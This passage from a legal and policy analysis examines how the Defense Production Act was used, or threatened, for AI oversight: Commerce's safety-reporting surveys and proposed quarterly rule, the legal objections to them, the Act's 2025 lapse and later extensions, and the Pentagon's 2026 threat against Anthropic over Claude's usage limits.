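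The government probably received fewer safety test results than the fact sheet implied. If almost no finished model exceeded the threshold, the order required almost no results, unless the survey asked about smaller models too. Companies may also have volunteered more than they had to. Any results the government received would have been hard to compare. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had committed to a set of categories for their tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard.

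### The proposed rule for quarterly reports

The survey demanded information only once, while the order called for it on an ongoing basis. On 9 September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would make the reporting regular, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024).

Under the existing regulations, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* (2024) explains, nobody had to respond until the bureau issued a survey. The new rule would have required companies to work out for themselves whether they were covered and report to the bureau if they were.

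Under the procedure in the Federal Register (2024), a covered person would email the bureau each quarter if it had done a training run above the threshold or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. "Covered person" included US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an answer, with extensions available for clarifications. After reporting an activity, a company would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row.

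The rule also changed some of the order's terms:

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | Same |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster networking | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
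| Cluster location | One data center | No such condition |
| Plans covered | Any planned activity | Activity planned within six months |
| Topics | Training, weights, red-team tests | The same, plus other safety, reliability and national security matters |

The topic in the last row widened the reporting duty considerably. In its explanation of the rule, Commerce attributed all four topics to section 4.2(a)(i) of the order, but the order lists only three. Commerce added the fourth, which covered any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The rule also provided that the bureau's questions "may not be limited to" the four topics, so a company would have known when its reports were due but not what it might have to include.

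The Commerce Department estimated that the reports would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that averages about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of full-time work for one person.

The bureau took comments until 11 October, and some respondents wanted more reporting. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) asked for broader quarterly reports that would give a more accurate picture of red-team results and safety practices. He also wanted a confidential channel for workers at AI companies and a registry to track large collections of chips. These proposals addressed a weakness in the rule, which relied on companies to describe themselves accurately.

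Some also worried that the reports would be worth stealing. At a House hearing in March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the government would be creating a "target list" for foreign hackers. The Commerce Department called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

### What the reports could and could not do

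Officials could have used the reports to learn of very large training runs months in advance, locate the biggest computing clusters, and find out how well companies guarded their model weights. They would also have seen some of the companies' own evidence about dangerous capabilities. Outsiders had little access to such information unless companies published it.

The reporting requirements gave the government no power to stop a training run, delay a release or license a model. A company that willfully refused to report could have been prosecuted under section 705, but one that reported alarming test results and then released the model anyway would have complied with section 4.2(a).

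Officials described the reporting requirement differently to different audiences. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar". When Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers complained at a House hearing in December 2023 that the order "moves us into a permission based approval process", Saif Khan of the Commerce Department replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". Khan was right about the text, because Section 4.2(a) set no safety standard for companies to meet.

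McMorris Rodgers still had a point about how such a system could work in practice. A company that announces its plans and receives detailed questions may hesitate to proceed until officials seem satisfied. Officials with advance notice could also use other laws, or the stronger parts of the Defense Production Act. In 2026, Lawfare listed the Act among the few laws a president might try to use to require vetting of AI models.

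### Commerce's case under section 705

Commerce based the rule on its authority to study whether American industry can support the national defense. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models to improve their equipment, makers of satellites and radar use them to clean up signals, and cybersecurity companies use them to detect attacks. It argued that larger models could improve all these products further, and that American defense companies will need them because other countries are trying to build such models into their own defenses.

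Commerce argued that the government must know how many companies can build these models and whether it should stimulate their development. Title III funding is one way to do so. Commerce said the government must also know whether a model is reliable enough for work in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate it. The government also needs to know what hostile groups could do with such models, so that it can decide whether the defense industry needs new investment or better safeguards.

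The argument is strongest for questions about planned models, computing capacity and the security of model weights, because a defense planner would ask similar questions about a shipyard or a chip factory. It also applies to reliability tests, since the military may well want to buy the models. The case for reporting tests on biological weapons is somewhat weaker, though the Act counts preventing terrorism as part of national defense. Tests on whether a model could "influence real or virtual events" are the hardest to connect to the defense industry.

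Alan Estevez, the head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the AI rule by citing the bureau's long history of industrial-base surveys. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) places the rule among these regular surveys of key industries. They usually begin when another agency, such as the Defense Department or NASA, asks for one. The bureau sends mandatory questions on matters like employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, then uses the answers to judge where American manufacturing is weakening.

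The surveys have continued under President Trump. In November 2026, the Pentagon and the bureau announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities, according to Newsroom America. Its questions cover the obstacles to additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in the defense industry, including the cost and time of getting parts qualified for use.

The 3D-printing survey shows how ordinary the power is and how far Commerce had stretched it. In both surveys, Commerce was looking for problems in an industry that matters to defense. But it surveys manufacturers to learn what prevents them from supplying more, whereas much of the AI inquiry concerned what might go wrong if companies supplied their product to everyone. The 2024 rule would also have continued indefinitely, while an industrial-base survey normally ends with an assessment.

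The rule's open-ended questions were probably more vulnerable to legal challenge than its continuing duty to report. Officials must define the scope of a section 705 inquiry in advance, and a rule that lets the bureau ask about almost any risk to national security comes close to leaving the scope undefined. The continuing duty fits the statute well enough, because section 705 lets the president require "reports" and "the keeping of such records" by regulation.

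### The objections

By January 2024, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were all trying to undo the order. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who was helping to draft AI legislation, objected that "There's not a national emergency" on AI. This fails as a legal argument because section 705 does not require an emergency. By contrast, section 4.2(c) of the order, which concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies, used a separate law that does require a declared emergency, and Biden cited one dating from 2015. Rounds also told reporters that his party would "like to do this with legislation". That is a stronger objection, though it is more about who should decide than about what section 705 means.

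In February 2024, twenty Republican state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, wrote to Raimondo, arguing that the Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense but gives no authority to supervise the development of a new technology. They wrote that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, quoted their letter at the March hearing recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024).

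This describes Title I much better than it describes the whole Act. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, an earlier paper from a Georgetown University research center, stresses that the Act contains many different authorities and is not limited to military matters. Title VII does not order the production of anything, and Congress expressly allowed its use for studies. The attorneys general had a stronger argument when they questioned whether the administration really wanted a study. Biden's own officials had spoken of making sure that models were safe before release, which sounds more like supervision.

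Mace, who chaired the hearing, asked what the order had to do with defense production. She called it "quite frankly, illegal" and added that the new powers had "no logical sunset", because AI is not a temporary emergency. The powers did have a legal expiry date, since section 705 was due to lapse with most of the Act on 30 September 2025. Her complaint makes more sense as a prediction that Congress would renew the Act as usual and the reports would continue indefinitely.

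At the same hearing, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute argued that the order moved American technology policy from letting companies innovate without permission toward a more precautionary approach, while Congress was still debating which approach to take. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Gerald Connolly, defended the order in his opening statement as a balance between innovation and fairness, and agreed that Congress had more work to do. He did not discuss whether the Act authorized the reports.

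Mehra (2025) makes the fullest legal case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. She concedes that the words of section 705 are broad and that Biden "plausibly" drew his authority from them. But she argues that the president may collect information only for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act, which exists to make sure that defense goods are available. She adds that AI was not in short supply, and that much of the order was about discrimination, lost jobs and other harms with no clear link to defense. She concludes that the reports would have served mainly to inform future regulation.

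Some of Mehra's criticism does not apply to section 4.2(a). The passages she quotes about ethical development, labeling and social harms come from the order's general statements of purpose and policy. Section 4.2(a) refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and most of its requirements concerned security or dangerous capabilities. Section 705 also does not require a shortage. Mehra argues that presidents have used the Act for active or foreseeable crises, but she also quotes its aim of meeting defense needs in "peacetime". Industrial-base surveys are usually done to find weaknesses before a crisis.

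Her point about purpose is harder to dismiss. She cites *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court case about President Clinton's order on government contractors, for the rule that an executive order needs a clear "nexus" with the aims of the statute behind it. The court struck down Clinton's order for a different reason, a conflict with federal labor law, so the case is guidance at most. Still, a judge applying that test would ask how the government planned to use the Act if a developer reported that its model could help someone make a pathogen. The Commerce Department said it might need to invest in defenses or ensure adequate safeguards. The Act lets the government pay for defenses, but gives it no general power to impose safeguards on a private developer.

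Mehra did not rule out compulsory reports. She thought courts would probably defer to an order from President Trump that required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. Her view is therefore closer to Commerce's position than the title of Mace's hearing suggests. If the government may demand that information for defense reasons, the dispute is only over which questions it may ask and how well it must explain them.

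### The major questions doctrine

Mehra's other main argument relies on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts want clear words from Congress before they read a statute as granting a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to reject a claim that an old provision of the Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Court explained that when the history and breadth of a claimed power are extraordinary, judges should "hesitate before concluding that Congress meant to confer such authority".

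Under the doctrine, a court can reject a reading that the statute's words would otherwise allow. It might agree that a safety report is "information" but still conclude that Congress did not intend a law about defense production to authorize a national system for overseeing AI.

Mehra argued that the order might have been significant enough for the doctrine to apply. She had no figure for its cost, but expected companies to need specialist staff and thought compliance could delay new products. She also cited the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states during 2024 as a sign of the issue's political importance. The doctrine has mostly applied to agency regulations, so she had to argue that courts might extend it to an executive order. Someone challenging a final Commerce rule would not have needed to make that argument.

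Commerce had good answers to objections about cost and the statute's text. Even at $500 an hour, its estimate of 5,000 hours comes to $2.5 million a year for the whole industry, which is trivial compared with the cost of training the models. Congress gave the president an explicit power to demand information, and officials had long used it on other industries. A reporting duty also leaves a company free to build and sell what it likes, unlike the rule for power plants in the *West Virginia* case.

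A challenger would have replied that the rule was significant for the authority it claimed, not for the paperwork. If the Act covers AI safety in general, the next rule could require much more. That worry applies more strongly to the rule's catch-all questions than to the three topics in the order.

Mehra thought that courts would be slower to apply the doctrine where a president acts on foreign affairs or national security. That now looks less certain, because the Supreme Court has since used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. But tariffs impose huge costs directly, unlike quarterly reports.

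No court ruled on these legal questions. The January 2024 survey was probably lawful, at least where it asked about capacity, plans and security. The quarterly rule was more vulnerable to a legal challenge, mostly because of what Commerce had added to the order. Even people who wanted more oversight saw limits to the Act. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, ranks the Act among the most promising laws then available, but concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing models would "almost certainly require new legislation". *The White House Chapter*, from the Center for American Progress, also lists the Act among existing powers that a White House might be able to use on AI.

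### Revocation before any renewal vote

Trump had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce had not finalized the quarterly reporting rule that the order required it to write, so the rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule only as a proposal.

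Commerce could still survey AI companies under section 705 after the revocation, because that authority came from Executive Order 13603, the 2012 delegation, which remained in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some tasks in Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI resemble those in Biden's, but Trump's order expands voluntary oversight and does not require licensing or clearance.

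Congress never used a renewal to approve, limit or forbid the reports, because no renewal came up while the order was in force. Trump revoked the order more than eight months before the Act was due to expire. Members held hearings and complained to the press, but opponents had no renewal bill to attach a ban to, and Biden could have vetoed a separate bill banning the reports.

The timing also limits what anyone can infer from Congress's silence. Courts sometimes treat the renewal of a law without changes as a sign that Congress accepts how officials have openly used it. Commerce could make that argument for ordinary industrial-base surveys, which it was conducting when Congress renewed the Act in 2009, 2014 and 2018, but not for the AI reports, which began after the 2018 vote. Mehra, writing in the month of the revocation, expected the 2025 renewal to bring a serious fight over the president's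 powers under the Act. By then the AI reporting requirement was no longer in force, so Congress would have had to take up the question on its own initiative.

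## The lapse of October and November 2025

Most of the Act expired on 30 September 2025 because its extension was part of a spending bill that the Senate would not pass. Six weeks later Congress restored the powers, changing only the expiration date. Congress did not take up the AI reports in 2025, and the fight over presidential power that Mehra had expected did not happen by the September deadline.

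### How the deadline passed

On 10 April 2025, almost six months before the lapse, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, and Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, introduced S. 1452. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *To extend certain authorities under the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025), is one sentence that changes the expiry date from 30 September 2025 to 30 September 2026. Congress never enacted it as a separate law. According to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert to contractors from the law firm Haynes Boone, the Senate put a one-year extension into section 6027 of its annual defense authorization bill, but that bill was not due to pass until later in the year.

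The House chose a shorter extension. Its stopgap spending bill, H.R. 5371, would have funded the government and kept the Act in force until 21 November. The House passed it by 217 votes to 212 on 19 September (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025). The Senate rejected it the same day and again on 30 September. The government's funding and the Act's powers both expired at midnight that night.

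Supporters of the bill lost 12 procedural votes in the Senate between 1 October and 4 November. They won one on 9 November with 60 votes to 40, the minimum needed. The Senate passed an amended bill the next day, and the House agreed by 222 to 209 on 12 November. President Trump signed it within hours, after a shutdown of 42 days.

Most of the bill's opponents were Democrats who wanted to extend expiring health insurance subsidies. There is no sign that any member of Congress blocked the bill to end or limit the Act. The House's spending bill, the Senate's defense bill and the Scott–Warren bill would all have extended the Act without changing its powers.

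Two research programs for small businesses expired on the same night as the Act. Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, notes that members of Congress had proposed everything from a short extension of those programs to making them permanent. None of the proposals advanced, and neither the spending bill nor the defense bill extended the programs, although both bills included the Act.

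Haynes Boone says that the Act expired "amid ongoing policy debate over the statute's scope". That debate probably explains why Congress had no long renewal ready, rather than why the short one failed. The bills that the Congressional Research Service listed in February 2026, none of which concerned AI, show some of the changes members wanted. One would have given more duties to the chair of the interagency committee on the Act. Others would have stopped the president from refusing Title III money to companies because they work with fossil fuels, or added housing to the definition of national defense.

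Congress still bears some responsibility for the lapse. The Senate could have taken up S. 1452 at any time from April on, including during the shutdown, but its leaders apparently did not consider the loss of the powers urgent enough to try. The president would have lost the powers for those six weeks however he had used them, so the lapse gave him no reason to use them differently.

### What stopped and what continued

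From 1 October, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add a priority rating to a contract that lacked one. They also could not make new Title III awards or issue new demands for information under section 705. The largest loss by volume was the power to issue priority ratings. Haynes Boone cites Congress's auditors, who counted more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders in fiscal years 2018 to 2024. That is an average of nearly 1,000 a day, or about 40,000 every six weeks.

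Work already under way continued because of a savings clause, section 717(c). As codified in the U.S. Code, the clause says that the end of any part of the Act does not affect payments or performance under any "contract, guarantee, commitment or other obligation" entered into under the Act before the expiry date. It also lets the government protect money it has already advanced and wind up loans it has guaranteed. A neighboring provision gives any agency created under an expired part of the Act up to six months to close down.

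The boundary between old work and new orders is less clear. Many military purchases use umbrella contracts, under which the government agrees on general terms once and then orders what it needs over several years. Haynes Boone thinks agencies could "arguably" place new rated orders under an umbrella contract that already carried a rating, since each order helps carry out the original deal. The argument is reasonable, but if it is accepted, much of the priorities power would continue through a long lapse.

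Subcontracts raise a similar problem. A company building radars under a rated contract from August might need to buy parts in October. The purchase order is new, but it is also part of carrying out the August contract, because the company cannot finish the radars without the parts. If the supplier puts the order behind its other work, the government has few ways to respond, because the criminal penalty for refusing rated orders expired with the rest of Title I before the supplier's refusal.

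A supplier that obeyed was safer, because the liability shield in section 707 stayed in force. The shield covers even invalid orders, so it should protect a supplier that accepted a new rating in October without realizing the agency had no power to issue it.

### What happened in practice

The clearest documented effect of the lapse was on the government's plan, announced in October, to buy a 10 percent stake in Trilogy Metals, a minerals exploration company. The company then disclosed that the deal would not close until Congress had reauthorized the Act, according to Inside Government Contracts.

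The Pentagon completed two other Title III investments just before the Act lapsed. Systima Technologies in Washington state and R.E. Darling in Arizona received a combined $32.7 million to expand production of solid rocket motors. In an announcement carried by I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, the Pentagon dated both investments to 30 September and said the shutdown had delayed the news. Officials may have been hurrying to beat the Act's expiry, or equally to commit money before the fiscal year ended that night, as agencies do every September.

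The effects of the lapse are hard to separate from those of the shutdown, which would have stopped most new awards anyway. *How Does the Government Shutdown Impact the U.S. Industrial Base?*, a guide for the defense industry from the think tank CSIS, explains that companies could keep working on contracts the government had already funded. Agencies could not commit new money except for a few protected activities, such as safeguarding life and property. Many contracting officials were on furlough. Inside Government Contracts concluded that new awards were unlikely until the government reopened, even if Congress renewed the Act sooner.

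The lapse had a separate effect mainly where money was still available. For example, an agency could sign a contract for protected work in October but could not give it priority over the supplier's commercial orders.

Both law firms told contractors that existing work would continue, though Covington's lawyers warned companies waiting for Title III money to expect delays. Neither firm reported a supplier refusing a rated order. Refusal would have made little commercial sense, because Haynes Boone and others expected Congress to restore the powers, and a supplier that depends on the Pentagon has to deal with it afterward.

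### A hypothetical: AI reports during the lapse

The lapse did not interrupt any AI reporting, because the government no longer required it. Suppose Biden's order had survived and the quarterly reporting rule had been in force when the Act lapsed on 1 October 2025. Suppose also that an AI developer had willfully failed to file a report due on 15 July, had another due on 15 October, and was providing cloud computing to the Pentagon under a rated contract signed in August.

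The government could still prosecute the developer for the failure in July. The savings clause covers contracts and money and does not mention penalties. Section 706 preserves prosecutions for earlier offenses, but it is one of the sections that expire, so that guarantee might expire with it. Section 109 of title 1 of the U.S. Code, a general statute, largely solves this problem. Under it, the expiry of a temporary law does not cancel a penalty already incurred unless that law expressly says so.

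It is less clear whether the developer must still hand over the July report. Commerce could call the overdue report an "other obligation" under the savings clause, but the clause covers obligations "entered into", and a company does not enter into a duty that a regulation imposes on it. Courts also tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, here contracts, guarantees and commitments. Commerce would do better to rely on section 706 and sue over a liability that already existed on 30 September. A judge might agree and order the developer to file the report, or might decide that only the penalty survives. Commerce could not simply issue a new subpoena for the same information.

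The developer probably has no duty to file on 15 October. The rule would still be in the Code of Federal Regulations, but a regulation cannot require more than the statute authorizing it allows. Commerce's best argument would rest on the two-year phrase in section 705, but the sunset clause probably overrides that phrase.

A developer that wanted to cooperate would also have a reason to wait. If section 705 has expired, its confidentiality rules no longer protect the details of training runs and security that the developer would send the government. Federal trade secret laws would still apply, but they were not written for this program.

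A request sent before the lapse is harder to classify if the answer was due during it. If Commerce sent questions on 15 September, the duty to answer arose while the Act was in force, but the developer could not be late until the rule's 30 days ran out on 15 October. Section 706 preserves liabilities from before the lapse, but it is unclear whether these include a duty to give an answer that was not yet due.

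The cloud contract is more clearly protected. The developer must keep providing the service, the Pentagon can keep paying for it, and the liability shield protects the developer if other customers get less computing time as a result. It is less clear whether the contract keeps its priority rating, because the savings clause preserves the "carrying out" of the contract and does not mention the rating. The rating probably survives too, since a contractor that had agreed to put the Pentagon first would not be carrying out the same contract if it stopped doing so. If the Pentagon asked for twice as many processors in October, the clause's protection would depend on whether the August contract already allowed for such an order.

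Most of the compulsory reporting would therefore have stopped during the lapse, leaving a gap in information for anyone relying on the Act to oversee AI. Meanwhile, the government's contract for AI computing continued, so the government could still use the technology it had already ordered.

### Three extensions in ten months

Congress has moved the expiry date three times since the lapse, each time in a larger law.

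| Law | Signed | New expiry date | Main purpose of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Law 119-37, section 130 | 12 November 2025 | 30 January 2026 | Reopening the government |
| Public Law 119-60 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 | Annual defense authorization |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, section 2004 | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 | Stopgap funding |

The first of these laws may have erased the lapse retroactively. Section 130 of *Public Law 119-37* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the sunset clause to be applied as if it contained the January date. Under section 119, the period the spending provisions cover "shall be considered to have begun on October 1, 2025". Congress excluded section 125, on a financial penalty for human trafficking and related crimes, from that rule by specifying that it "shall not apply retroactively". Section 130 has no such exclusion,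 which suggests that Congress backdated the Act's renewal.

The contrary argument is that section 119 is about funding and was not meant to revive regulatory powers. When Congress backdated the December 1991 stopgap, it said so in a separate sentence, which the U.S. Code reproduces, but it wrote no such sentence for the Act in 2025. The Congressional Research Service still lists October and November 2025 as a lapse.

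In the hypothetical, backdating would let Commerce argue that the developer had owed the October report after all. From 12 November, Commerce could probably demand the report but, as with the backdated renewals of 1991, could not have the developer prosecuted for missing the original deadline.

The second extension, in the defense authorization act, moved the expiration date to 30 September 2026. Scott and Warren had proposed the same date in April 2025, before the lapse.

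The third began as H.R. 6500, a bill about trade with Africa. The Senate replaced its text with a stopgap spending measure and passed it 90 to 6 on 8 August 2026. The House approved it 370 to 48 on 1 September under suspension of the rules, and this time the powers did not lapse. Smith (2026), in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, reports both votes and counts 28 days between the signing and the end of the fiscal year.

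Section 2004 of the final text, printed in the Congressional Record, changes the date in the sunset clause from September 30, 2026 to December 11, 2026. The section is separate from the funding provisions, so a full-year defense budget enacted before that date would not by itself extend the Act or end it early. The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) names transportation and veterans' programs among the extensions in the law but does not mention the Act.

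Members' views of the Act are hard to infer from these votes because each renewal, like the one in 2018, was a small part of a much larger bill. The Congressional Research Service notes that separate bills have historically been the most common way to renew the Act, but Congress has not enacted one since 2014.

The Commerce Department does not seem to plan around the expiry date. On 6 August 2026, it published an allocation order meant to keep certain critical materials in the United States, as Morgan Lewis' *From Critical Materials to Bid Protests* (2026) describes. The order is to last one year, though the Act then had less than eight weeks left and the Senate had not yet voted on the extension.

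If the powers lapse on 11 December, the order will still have almost eight months to run. A company that wanted to export the materials could argue that the savings clause does not preserve the allocation order, because the government issued it and nobody "entered into" it as an obligation. The wording of section 717(c) probably supports that argument.

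## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic

In February 2026, when the Act had about seven months left to run, the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Biden's 2023 order had only required AI developers to report to the government, but the Pentagon was probably threatening to use the command powers in Title I. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon turned to a different law without issuing an order under the Act, so no court ruled on what Title I would have allowed.

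### From the January memorandum to the Friday deadline

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy memorandum meant to turn the military into an "AI-first" force. In it, he told the purchasing chief of the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July (Department of War, 2026). He also said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

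Anthropic's contract conflicted with that language. The Pentagon had agreed to terms that ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon also depended on Claude. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reports that Claude was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems.

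Relations worsened after the military used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns about that use with Palantir, the software company through which the military accessed Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied it.

Hegseth, the Pentagon's top lawyer and several other senior officials met Amodei on Tuesday 24 February. Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday evening to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Act to force it to tailor its model to the military's needs.

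Amodei publicly refused on Thursday. Around noon Washington time on Friday, Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026) still described the Pentagon as ready to take unprecedented steps. The Pentagon ultimately chose the supply chain designation, which a federal judge ruled illegal in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

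### The reasons each side gave

The Pentagon's main argument was that it should decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses. According to S&P Global, the Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools during an emergency. The January memorandum also argued for speed, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people intend.

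In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed that military decisions belong to the department and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the company's limit on autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are not reliable enough, so using them this way would endanger troops and civilians. He acknowledged that such weapons might one day prove critical, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability.

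Amodei defended the surveillance limit on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He wrote that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

The phrase "any lawful use" therefore mattered most for surveillance, where Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid something that Congress had not. If the law had already banned everything Anthropic was worried about, the Pentagon's clause would have excluded it too, and the two sides would have had much less to argue about. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, and that Anthropic would probably have been much more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had done so.

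Amodei also called the Pentagon's two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. The threats made some sense together as a bargaining position. A defense official told Axios that "we need them and we need them now", and a buyer may well see a supplier it needs but cannot control as a risk. In court, though, government lawyers would have struggled to explain why the military should be able to force a company to supply a product while warning other military contractors not to use it.

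### What the Pentagon was demanding

Accounts of the threat differ on what the Pentagon would have ordered. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to use the software even if the company did not agree. A senior official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, "without any safeguards". The Associated Press's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, by Grantham-Philips, mentions both a model without built-in safety limits and a contract without the ethical restrictions.

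A contract limits what the customer may do with the model, while training shapes what the model will do, including which requests it refuses. If Anthropic had deleted the two limits from its contract, Claude might still have refused some of the tasks they covered.

Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, describe the threat as an attempt to make a company redesign "the safety architecture of its product" and call it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. That may be fair if the Pentagon wanted the model retrained, but it is an overstatement if the Pentagon only wanted two restrictions removed from a contract.

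### Faster access to the existing model

If the Pentagon had only wanted priority over Anthropic's other customers, it could have used the priorities power. When Claude receives more requests than Anthropic's computers can handle, a rated order would put the Pentagon's first. Rozenshtein notes that the government already uses this power routinely, including for software and IT services.

Another of the memorandum's goals was to have the latest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. The power would suit that goal too, because every rated order carries a delivery date.

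Anthropic would have had few grounds for objecting. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 15* (2025), a buyer may not use a rated order to get more than it needs or to get items earlier than necessary. Anthropic could have disputed the order on either point, but the Pentagon would usually know better than its supplier what it needed. The company would have had a stronger case if the Pentagon had ordered an unreleased model, which might have come under the exception for items a supplier makes only for its own use.

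The Act's text clearly supports the government on priority access, and Rozenshtein says this authority was not at issue in the dispute. But priority access would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because Claude would have come with the same two limits.

### The same model without the contractual limits

Rozenshtein thought this was the most likely demand. The government would argue that it was ordering an existing product, with the same weights and capabilities, on different terms. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them.

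The Pentagon could have tried compelled contracting, which would have meant writing a new contract without the limits, giving it a priority rating and ordering Anthropic to accept it. Rating the existing contract would not have been enough, because a rating changes an order's priority but not its other terms.

Anthropic could then have relied on the rule that lets a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". The government could plausibly have replied that "terms of sale" covers things like price, delivery and warranty, not what a buyer does with the product afterward, or that Anthropic's terms were not regularly established, because the company had told the Pentagon it was willing to adapt its usage policies. Anthropic's best response would have been that it had negotiated over other terms but had never sold the military Claude without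 these two terms.

Commerce could also have removed this ground for refusal. The Code of Federal Regulations lets suppliers refuse on the listed grounds "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", a condition that applies to every rated order, not only emergency ones. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, told Grantham-Philips that the government might try to overrule a refusal. But a direction from Commerce can only remove an exception that Commerce created, so Anthropic could still have argued that the Act does not let the government rewrite a supplier's terms.

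Two passages in the Act support that argument. The government may compel a company to accept a contract only for the purpose of "assuring such priority", and Anthropic was not making the Pentagon wait. Section 707 also forbids suppliers to give rated orders worse terms than comparable unrated ones. That rule would be odd if the government could dictate the terms, and it entitles the military only to equal treatment. Anthropic would have needed to show that it held comparable civilian customers to similar limits.

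The allocations power gives the government a better argument. It lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for the national defense, and a government lawyer could call the removal of the two limits a condition. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, calls this wording "broad, if not breathtaking" in his 2021 paper for CSET. He found that the executive branch had apparently not used the power since the Korean War, apart from a contingency plan for civilian aircraft, so nobody had tested what its "conditions" could include. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording "arguably tilts in the government's direction".

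The regulations, which Rozenshtein does not discuss, lean toward the opposite conclusion. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* (2026), Commerce may issue allocation orders only if priority orders cannot secure enough supply for defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It must first prepare a plan that describes the supply problem and assesses the effect on civilian buyers, and its orders must spread the burden equitably among suppliers. A supplier may not respond by imposing worse terms than it had "prior to receiving the allocation order", which suggests that its earlier terms continue.

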